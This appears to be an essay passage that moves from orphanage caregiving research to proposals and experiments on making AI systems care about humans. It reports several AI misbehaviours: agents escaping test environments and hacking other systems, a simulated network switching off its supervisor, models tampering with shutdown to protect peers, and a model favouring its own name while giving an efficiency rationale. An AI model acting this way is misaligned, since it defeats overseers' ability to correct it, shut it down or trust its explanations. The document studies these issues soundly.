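These changes let a caregiver and a child spend much more time together. Under the old system, a caregiver who worked 35 percent of days would have seen a newborn on about 32 days before the baby moved to other staff at three months. Under the new one, a primary caregiver who worked 60 percent of days would see the same child on about 220 days in a year.

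Baby Home 13 received both changes. Baby Home 3 received only the training, and Baby Home 12 carried on as before.

### Effects on caregivers and children

Groark and colleagues report early results from Baby Home 13, using data available by May 2003. Observers scored 47 caregivers on the HOME scale, a checklist of how well adults and surroundings support a child's development. The average score rose 16 percent, from 31.1 to 36.0. More than half of this increase came from scores for learning materials and variety of experience, which new toys and rearranged wards would improve even if caregivers felt no differently. Scores for responsiveness to children rose 7 percent.

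Ratings of how caregivers interacted with individual children are better evidence of warmth. In 46 caregiver-child pairs, the primary caregiver's positive emotion and involvement were 10 percent higher than the researchers would have expected without the project. Caregivers also became less anxious and depressed. Before the changes, they had feared that they would have more work and could not cope with mixed groups.

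The researchers tested children with the Battelle inventory, which covers movement, language, thinking, social behaviour and everyday skills. They used scores from before the changes to predict how each child would have developed without them, then compared the prediction with the child's score at least four months after the changes were complete.

| Children | Number | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
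|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 59 | 207.9 | 228.3 | 10 percent |
| Moderate disability | 23 | 212.9 | 244.9 | 15 percent |
| Severe disability | 27 | 106.7 | 148.9 | 40 percent |

Children with severe disabilities, whom staff had neglected most, gained the most. Among typically developing children, the gains were largest in thinking, communication and social behaviour, and small in movement and everyday skills, which staff had taught before. This suggests that the new kind of care caused the gains, since extra practice with the tests would probably have improved every area. Children who had spent longer under the new system also gained more (a correlation of 0.29 after adjusting for age, sex and disability).

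The predictions may have been somewhat too low. They relied on comparing younger with older children before the project began. If families tended to adopt the children who were developing fastest, the older ones still in the home would have made normal progress look slower than it was. Making separate predictions for each level of disability only partly corrects this problem.

In the full results, which the St. Petersburg–USA Orphanage Research Team published in 2008, children did best in the home with both staff training and reorganisation, less well in the home with training alone, and worst in the home with neither. Training therefore seems to have helped even where staff still rotated, and the reorganisation seems to have added to its effect.

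### What three orphanages can establish

The researchers gave each treatment to a whole orphanage, so anything else that distinguished the three homes could have affected the results. Baby Home 13 was an unusual choice for the full treatment because two members of the research team worked there. The director of Baby Home 12, where nothing changed, thought traditional methods were better for children. Even before the project began, staff in these homes may have differed in their willingness to change.

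The researchers reduced this problem by measuring each home before and after the changes. Suppose that children's average score rises by 20 points in the home with both changes and by 5 in the home with none. Subtracting gives an effect of 15 points and removes any fixed difference between the homes. But if an enthusiastic director would have produced 6 of those points anyway, the true effect is 9, and subtracting cannot separate the director's contribution from that of the changes.

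Randomly assigning the treatments to the homes would have helped only a little. Three treatments can go to three homes in six ways, so if the project had no effect, differences between the homes would still put them in the predicted order one time in six. Testing hundreds of children does not solve this, because all the children in one home share its director, staff and routines.

The study also had no home that was reorganised without training its caregivers. Comparing Baby Homes 13 and 3 therefore indicates what steadier staffing adds when caregivers have been trained, but not what it would do alone. The reorganisation combined smaller groups, fewer caregivers, primary caregivers and new furniture, so the published comparison can't show how much each contributed.

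### Follow-ups and attempts elsewhere

The team found that the homes still differed in quality of care, and in the development of children leaving for families, for at least six years after the project. This makes it unlikely that staff were only performing well for visiting researchers, though a lasting difference between the homes that was unrelated to the project would produce the same result.

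*Development of children adopted to the United States following a social–emotional intervention* followed children for up to six and a half years after adoption. It compared 220 who had received the usual care with 94 from the training-only home and 45 from the home with both changes. Adoptive parents reported that children from the two changed homes were more securely attached and less indiscriminately friendly to strangers, and had fewer behaviour problems.

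Children who spent longer in the improved conditions were more securely attached but had poorer executive function, the ability to control attention and impulses. One likely reason for the poorer executive function is that more time in these conditions also meant more time in an orphanage. Children with more difficulties may also have waited longer for adoption.

All the follow-ups also depend on the original three homes. McCall, Groark and colleagues point out in *Early Caregiver-Child Interaction and Children's Development* that their studies rely on a single population. This keeps many background conditions similar, but only one home received each treatment, and retesting children from the same homes cannot make up for that.

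Evidence from other places is more limited. A *Case report* on institutions in Kazakhstan describes similar changes to wards and better growth among infants, but it had few infants and no adequate comparison group. *Sustainability of effects and secondary long-term outcomes* has the advantage of random assignment by institution, but it tested a two-week training course without any reorganisation. A year later, caregivers still reported less maltreatment and less approval of violence, but improvements in their relationships with children were only partial. Staff taught not to hit children may be less willing to admit doing so, and the trial had no direct observations to check their reports against.

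Training seems to work better when someone watches caregivers and gives them feedback, as in St. Petersburg. *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that workshops without supervision do not improve caregivers' skills.

Scientific American's *Anguish of the Abandoned Child* (2013) describes the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a Romanian trial launched in 2000 that compared foster care with life in an institution. The trial randomly assigned individual children, which removes most doubt about whether the groups differed to begin with. It can establish whether children benefit from moving to a foster family, but not which feature of the family helps, since a foster child gains a steady caregiver, a smaller group and a responsible adult all at once.

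### Continuity, responsibility, group size and expected loss

The caregivers in St. Petersburg were presumably no more related to the children after the project than before it, so kinship cannot explain why they became warmer. A shortage of adults cannot explain their earlier distance either, because the homes already had enough staff. How the homes divided up the work and what managers expected of staff must have mattered.

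Keeping the same caregivers probably helped, but warmer care does not depend on it entirely, since training had some effect in a home where staff kept rotating. Continuity is also not enough by itself, since some foster mothers in Dozier and Lindhiem's study were far less committed than others, even though all of them lived with the child.

Part of the apparent effect of continuity may come from making caregivers responsible for particular children. When nine adults share 13 children, each can leave a crying baby to someone else. A primary caregiver has fewer people to leave it to, and she will be there the next day if the child is still unhappy. In the ape and bat adoptions, too, one adult usually provided most of the care. But the primary caregivers in St. Petersburg had more responsibility for particular children and were also present more often, so the project cannot separate the effects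 of responsibility and presence. An orphanage could test the effect of responsibility by assigning each child a named caregiver on some wards but not others, while keeping everyone's shifts the same.

The evidence on group size is weaker. Halving the groups gave each caregiver more time for each child, but it happened alongside all the other changes. Dozier and Lindhiem's result is about the number of children a mother had fostered over the years, rather than the number in her care at once. A woman who fosters ten children one after another has to part with all of them, but she can give each her full attention. If she looks after ten at once, she may have little time for any of them, even if she never has to part with one.

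Caregivers can be warm toward children they expect to lose. The St. Petersburg staff had given the prospect of losing children as a reason for keeping their distance. During the project, about 40 percent of the children still left each year, yet caregivers became warmer and less anxious. The early results came too soon to show how caregivers coped when children they had grown close to left. But the homes still differed six years later, which suggests that these losses did not make staff return to their old habits.

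People also seem to differ in how they react to the prospect of loss. *Foster mothers' attachment styles and children's attachment security in middle childhood*, a study from Turkey, found that foster mothers who were insecure in their own relationships spoke of fearing loss, while secure foster mothers said they made no distinction between foster and biological children. The interviews cannot show whether fear made the insecure mothers hold back or difficulties with the child made them more afraid.

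It is less certain that the St. Petersburg caregivers became attached to the children as a committed foster mother does. Their managers had told them to be affectionate and supervised them while they learned, and a person can behave warmly at work without minding much when a child leaves. The project measured caregivers' behaviour, attitudes and mood. Researchers could find out whether the new arrangements also changed caregivers' attachment by asking how much they would miss each child, as the foster care researchers asked foster mothers.

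## Proposals to give AI systems a parent's care for humans

Foster and adoptive parents can become devoted to unrelated children, and some researchers hope to build AI systems that care about humans in a similar way. The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He expects AI systems to become much more intelligent than people and wants developers to give them "maternal instincts" while people are still in control.

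### Hinton's mother and baby

In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed giving AI systems a parent's care for humans. Egan reports his reasoning in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton thinks that any smart AI system with goals will soon also aim to stay alive and gain control. He does not believe that companies can keep such systems submissive, because a system much smarter than people would find ways around the restrictions. He knows of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one: a baby controlling its mother. He attributes the mother's behaviour to instinct and social pressure.

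Hinton also expects that most advanced AI systems would keep their maternal instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die. This argument depends on the system already caring strongly about people when it becomes able to change itself.

Hinton admitted that it was not clear to him how anyone could technically give AI systems a parent's care for humans. Asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really", according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026). He repeated the proposal at a Toronto conference in 2026, where BetaKit reports that he said, "We need to make them care more about us than they do about themselves," and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". He made the mother-child comparison again in Tenerife that October. Researchers still have no reliable method for making a superintelligent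 system put human safety first, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

### Replies from LeCun, Li and others

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's idea as "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes his own proposal, "objective-driven AI". Developers would build systems that could act only to complete objectives people gave them, within fixed guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, with many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

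The two proposals differ more than LeCun's description suggests. Hinton wants a system that looks after people because it cares about them, and he rejects submission because he expects it to fail. LeCun's system would obey because its design left it no other option. If Hinton is right that a smarter system will get around restrictions, LeCun has to show that his guardrails would be harder to escape than other restrictions.

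According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wrote that evolution hardwired parental instincts and that, as a side effect, people and many other species also tend to look after helpless or cute creatures of other species. This is the by-product explanation, and it gives some reason to hope that care built for one purpose could extend beyond it.

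The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected the comparison. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she told CNN, and called for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency". Her objection would apply even if Hinton's plan worked, because a baby does not make its own decisions. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, favored collaborative relationships between humans and AI over instilling human values in AI.

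Ben Goertzel, another computer scientist, held a view closer to Hinton's. Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that, after AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked into other organisations' systems, Goertzel called the models "not evil" but "amoral" and said developers needed to make AI care about humanity. He and Hinton share this goal, but neither explains how to reach it.

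### Why kinship does not settle the question

An AI system is not related to any human, so r in Hamilton's rule is zero. In an animal, kin selection could not favour care under that condition. But the rule describes how genes spread through a population, and developers do not select today's language models for how many offspring they leave. They train a network by adjusting its internal values so that its outputs score better on an objective they have chosen. If the objective rewards helping people, the network can come to help them without any benefit to relatives.

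Kinship would matter if developers did let AI systems reproduce and compete. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) simulated agents controlled by evolving neural networks in a simple environment where they could feed each other. The agents evolved to feed others, and as feeding became more common, they directed it more selectively at their own offspring. This was partly because they could recognise their offspring, but more because relatives tended to stay near each other. Selection of this kind would favour AI systems that looked after their own copies, but it would not favour looking after humans.

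Lack of kinship doesn't prevent an AI system from caring about people, but whether it cares depends on what it learns in training and how far that learning extends. Animals respond to cues rather than to kinship itself, and an AI system likewise responds to features of its training examples. If it learned to protect people who spoke politely and asked for help, it might neglect someone who did neither.

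### Byrnes's mechanism for caring about others

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to identify the mechanism that makes people care about one another, so that developers could build something similar. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) starts from the problem that genes cannot simply attach a reward or punishment to an idea such as a friend being sad. People learn most concepts, including that one, during their lives, so genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will represent it.

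Byrnes proposes a solution that starts with inborn detectors for other people in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". He guesses that the signal may arise in the medial preoptic area, which also organises parental behaviour. Other parts of the brain learn what usually accompanies the signal, so it can also switch on when the other person is absent.

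The signal then makes the brain briefly ignore the feelings of its own body, so any feeling it represents at that moment is likely to be one it associates with the other person. The brain has learned from its own experience what pleasure and distress are like, and it can use the same circuits to register how the other person seems to feel. Byrnes thinks this lasts a fraction of a second and may be just a learned association.

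The last step turns this information into motivation. Byrnes draws a circuit, which one can simplify to an equation:

V = a × f × p

V is how good or bad the situation feels to the observer, and p is how pleased the other person seems, with distress counting as negative. The observer's attitude to the other person, f, is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how important the encounter feels. Suppose a is 1 and the other person is distressed (p = −0.8). If f is 0.5, V is −0.4, so the observer feels bad and wants to help. If f is −0.5, V is +0.4, and the same mechanism produces spite instead of compassion, so the observer enjoys the other person's suffering.

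The circuit also produces a wish to be liked, because it responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or starts a conversation. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about the observer, so the observer learns to want that person to feel good about the observer in particular.

Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the learning that extends them, but calls the specific circuits speculative. The evidence from animals is inconclusive. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them, but concedes that a simpler mechanism, such as finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding, could explain this kind of helping.

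In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes applies the account to a hypothetical AI system that learns as the brain does. Its programmers would write a reward function containing two of the human drives. Sympathy Reward would make the system want people to feel good, and Approval Reward would make it want their approval. The programmers would leave out the drives behind spite.

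Byrnes sees serious problems with this plan. A system with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, since that would maximise pleasure. Approval Reward could prevent this by making the system take pride in honesty and in respecting people's wishes. But in Byrnes's imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist objects that people may behave well partly because someone could catch them misbehaving, and a system far more powerful than humans would have little to fear. The optimist replies that people can also care about how they would look to someone who doesn't exist, such as a cartoon character, so pride may not depend on the risk of being caught. The same doubt applies to the mother in Hinton's example, because he says social pressure is one of the two things that make her care for her baby.

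The system might also care about the wrong things. It could ignore humans, as most people ignore the welfare of bacteria, or spend resources on teddy bears. In Byrnes's account, inborn detectors direct people's sympathy mainly towards other people, and programmers would have to find a substitute for these detectors. Byrnes also suggests that people come to regard others as friends rather than enemies partly because good things happen when those others are around. A system that learned friendship this way might lose interest in humans who were no longer useful to it, whereas a human infant receives care for years before it can be useful to anyone.

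Beren Millidge has argued in an essay that empathy needs no special mechanism because it results naturally from learning to predict rewards. Millidge reasons that seeing someone else in pain resembles being in pain, so a brain that has learned to dislike its own pain will also dislike seeing others in pain. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, as when someone likes feta but not tofu. Developers might get some empathy without trying if Millidge is right, but they have to build it if Byrnes is right.

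### Simulated agents that help

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) provides some evidence on this disagreement. Yoshida and Man trained simulated agents to keep their own internal state within healthy limits, much as an animal has to keep itself fed. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's distress directly worsened the agent's own state. In all three environments tested, agents helped only when their partner's distress affected them directly. Knowing about the distress was not enough, which supports Byrnes, although agents in such simple worlds may lack the rich learned concepts that Millidge's argument depends on.

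The agents also learned to infer a partner's internal state from its signs, by assuming that the partner expressed feelings as they did. This would be harder between an AI system and a human, because their bodies are very different. Linking an agent's state to another's distress can also produce the wrong response. An AI system might avoid finding out that people were suffering, like an adult who walks away from a crying baby.

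*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) goes further by proposing to make AI systems themselves vulnerable, so that they share the situation of living things. It acknowledges that giving them a self-preservation drive is risky. The proposal also conflicts with Hinton's, because self-preservation is one of the goals he fears, and he wants care for people to outweigh it.

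Balogh tested Hinton's idea more directly in a simulation, with the change that a "mother" network first raises a "child" network to care for other people. People in a small simulated world ask for water, and the child has two steps to serve each request. It earns 3 points in thanks for bringing clean water, or it can earn points from its own task instead. Some of the water is poisoned. When the child proposes a harmful action, the mother ends the attempt and takes the right action itself.

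Balogh first proved that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs contain information about harm to others, the learner will behave the same way whatever counts as harm. In the simulation, reversing every harm label did not change such a learner's behavior. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of care, so these results do not show that they are indifferent.

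The simulation also shows why it is hard to make AI systems "care more about us than they do about themselves" with ordinary rewards. If the child loses c points for each harm, it will still neglect a request when its own task is worth more than 3 + c points. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 only raises this threshold from 13 to 103. If there is no limit to what the task can be worth, no penalty is large enough. Balogh therefore gave the child a separate measure of how acceptable each action was for the other person, and a veto that excluded unacceptable actions before the child compared rewards.

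With these protections, the child avoided all avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The veto protected the people asking for water, but it did not protect the mother, the supervisor who had taught the child to help them. When the child could switch her off, it did so if the thanks were worth less than about 82 percent of its own task. If the thanks were worth 3 points, the child switched her off for any task worth more than about 3.7 points.

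The results on new recipients are the most relevant to care for non-kin. A child network that had learned the names Anna and Béla failed in a quarter to a third of cases when a newcomer, Cili, needed help. Balogh then built a version that ignored names and described people by their situation, such as whether they needed water and how much time was left. After training with two people, it made no unsafe choice in worlds with up to 128 people. But Balogh chose the 27 categories that made this possible, and everyone in the larger worlds had the same needs as the first two people. Balogh offers no guarantee for needs outside those categories.

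The veto also means that the construction tests controlled behaviour more than it tests Hinton's claim that a caring system would want to keep caring. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism. In this respect, the construction is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a maternal instinct.

### How language models treat one another

Language models can act as parents if researchers assign them the role. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), researchers assigned moral types to agents run by a language model, and the agents divided resources within simulated families. Kin-focused parents put their offspring first, sometimes giving up nearly all their health points, while selfish parents hoarded resources. These results show that a model can follow a description of parental sacrifice, but not that it would make such sacrifices without one.

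In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed five language models in seven work settings and observed whether each comforted, helped or protected another AI model without being asked. On average, the models showed some form of concern in 27 to 38 percent of cases. All three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes one of the five models, Claude Opus 4.8, so other teams should repeat the work.

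The researchers then varied the conditions for Claude Opus 4.8.

| What the researchers varied | How the model responded |
|---|---|
| Distress expressed by another model working nearby | Kept to its own task up to moderate distress; almost always helped at high distress |
| Number of other conversations left unchecked if it stepped in to stop abuse | Always stepped in when fewer than three; less often as the number rose |
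| Size of the model it was asked to experiment on (66 models) | Voiced more concern about larger models (rank correlation 0.86) |
| Name shown for a model that needed resources | Shared 51 percent of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, and 15 percent with Claude labelled as GPT-5.5 |

The first two results resemble care in animals and people, which also depends on distress and on what the caregiver gives up. The result for size differs from a parent's response, since parents give most to the smallest and most helpless. It may still be reasonable, because a larger model might be more likely to be able to suffer, if any model can.

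The model favoured whatever carried its own name, and whether the model it was judging actually had that name made no significant difference. The label acted like a kin cue, much as a lamb's jacket does when a ewe nurses a strange lamb wearing it. Kin selection cannot have produced the model's preference. Cassel and colleagues suggest that the model may identify with the label or treat it as a sign of group membership. Either explanation would be a problem for Hinton's proposal, because no human carries that label.

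Responsibility may matter for AI systems too, as in the St. Petersburg orphanages. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a distressed model in 43 percent of cases when they managed it, but supported it in only 14 percent when they were its peers. But the messages and tasks also differed between the two AI settings, so the role may not explain the whole gap.

None of this establishes that the models cared. Cassel and colleagues point out that a model might comfort another because it had learned to avoid distressing text, to follow human manners or to be helpful in general. A model's explanations don't establish its motive either. When Claude shared resources with a model labelled as Claude, it usually said it was maximising efficiency, and when it refused a model with another label, it usually said it was focusing on its task. It rarely mentioned the label, although the label was what changed its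 behaviour. A model may also behave better if it suspects a test, though models mentioned this suspicion in fewer than 1 percent of the transcripts.

Concern for other AI systems could also harm people. Cassel and colleagues cite *Peer Preservation*, in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, sometimes by tampering with the shutdown mechanism. A system that cared about both humans and other AI systems would have to choose between them when people needed to shut down another AI system.

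None of these experiments trained a system to care for one kind of dependent and then tested it on another kind. The newcomers in Balogh's experiment had familiar needs. Cassel and colleagues varied the recipients but did not control what the models had already learned about care. A better experiment would train a model to look after children and hospital patients in written scenarios, then test whether it gave up part of its own task for dependents absent from training, such as prisoners or injured animals. Comparing it with a second model trained for equally long on unrelated material would show how much of the care came from the training in caregiving.

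### How far the comparison with parents holds

Hinton's example relies on mothers who care reliably for their children, but many parents don't. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, an essay by a father who regards parental love as a partial solution to the problem, concedes that such love is "not fail-safe", since some parents neglect or abuse their children. A society can survive this because other adults can step in. If one AI system became far more powerful than everything else, nobody could step in if it failed to care for humans.

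Parental care is also selective, in humans as well as sheep. A mother who would give up a great deal for her own baby may do little for her neighbour's. Hinton thinks countries could cooperate on the problem because they all want AI to support people rather than replace them. But each country could build a system that cared mainly for its own citizens. Such a system could be dangerous to other people, as a fiercely protective mother is to anyone she sees as a threat to her child.

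A caregiver's circumstances can weaken or end care, as group housing did in male striped mice and the prospect of losing the child does in some foster mothers. An AI system could likewise behave well in its developers' tests but differently once it had to compete with other systems. Testing it under scarcity, competition and long periods without supervision would reveal more than testing it under ordinary conditions.

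The capuchins that carried off howler infants showed that strong attraction to a dependent does not guarantee competent care. A baby can cry, but it cannot explain what its mother is doing wrong or make her stop. It depends on her wanting to help and understanding what it needs, so saying that it controls her overstates its power. People could tell an AI system much more than a baby can tell its mother, but this would protect them only if the system accepted correction.

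Successful parents also make themselves less necessary. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) warns that an AI caregiver could spoil people and make them passive, and argues that good care helps others become able to care for things themselves. Hinton seems to want something similar, since one of his slides in Toronto said that AI should want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". But a child eventually stops depending on its mother, whereas in his proposal the AI system would remain more capable than people, who could need its goodwill permanently.
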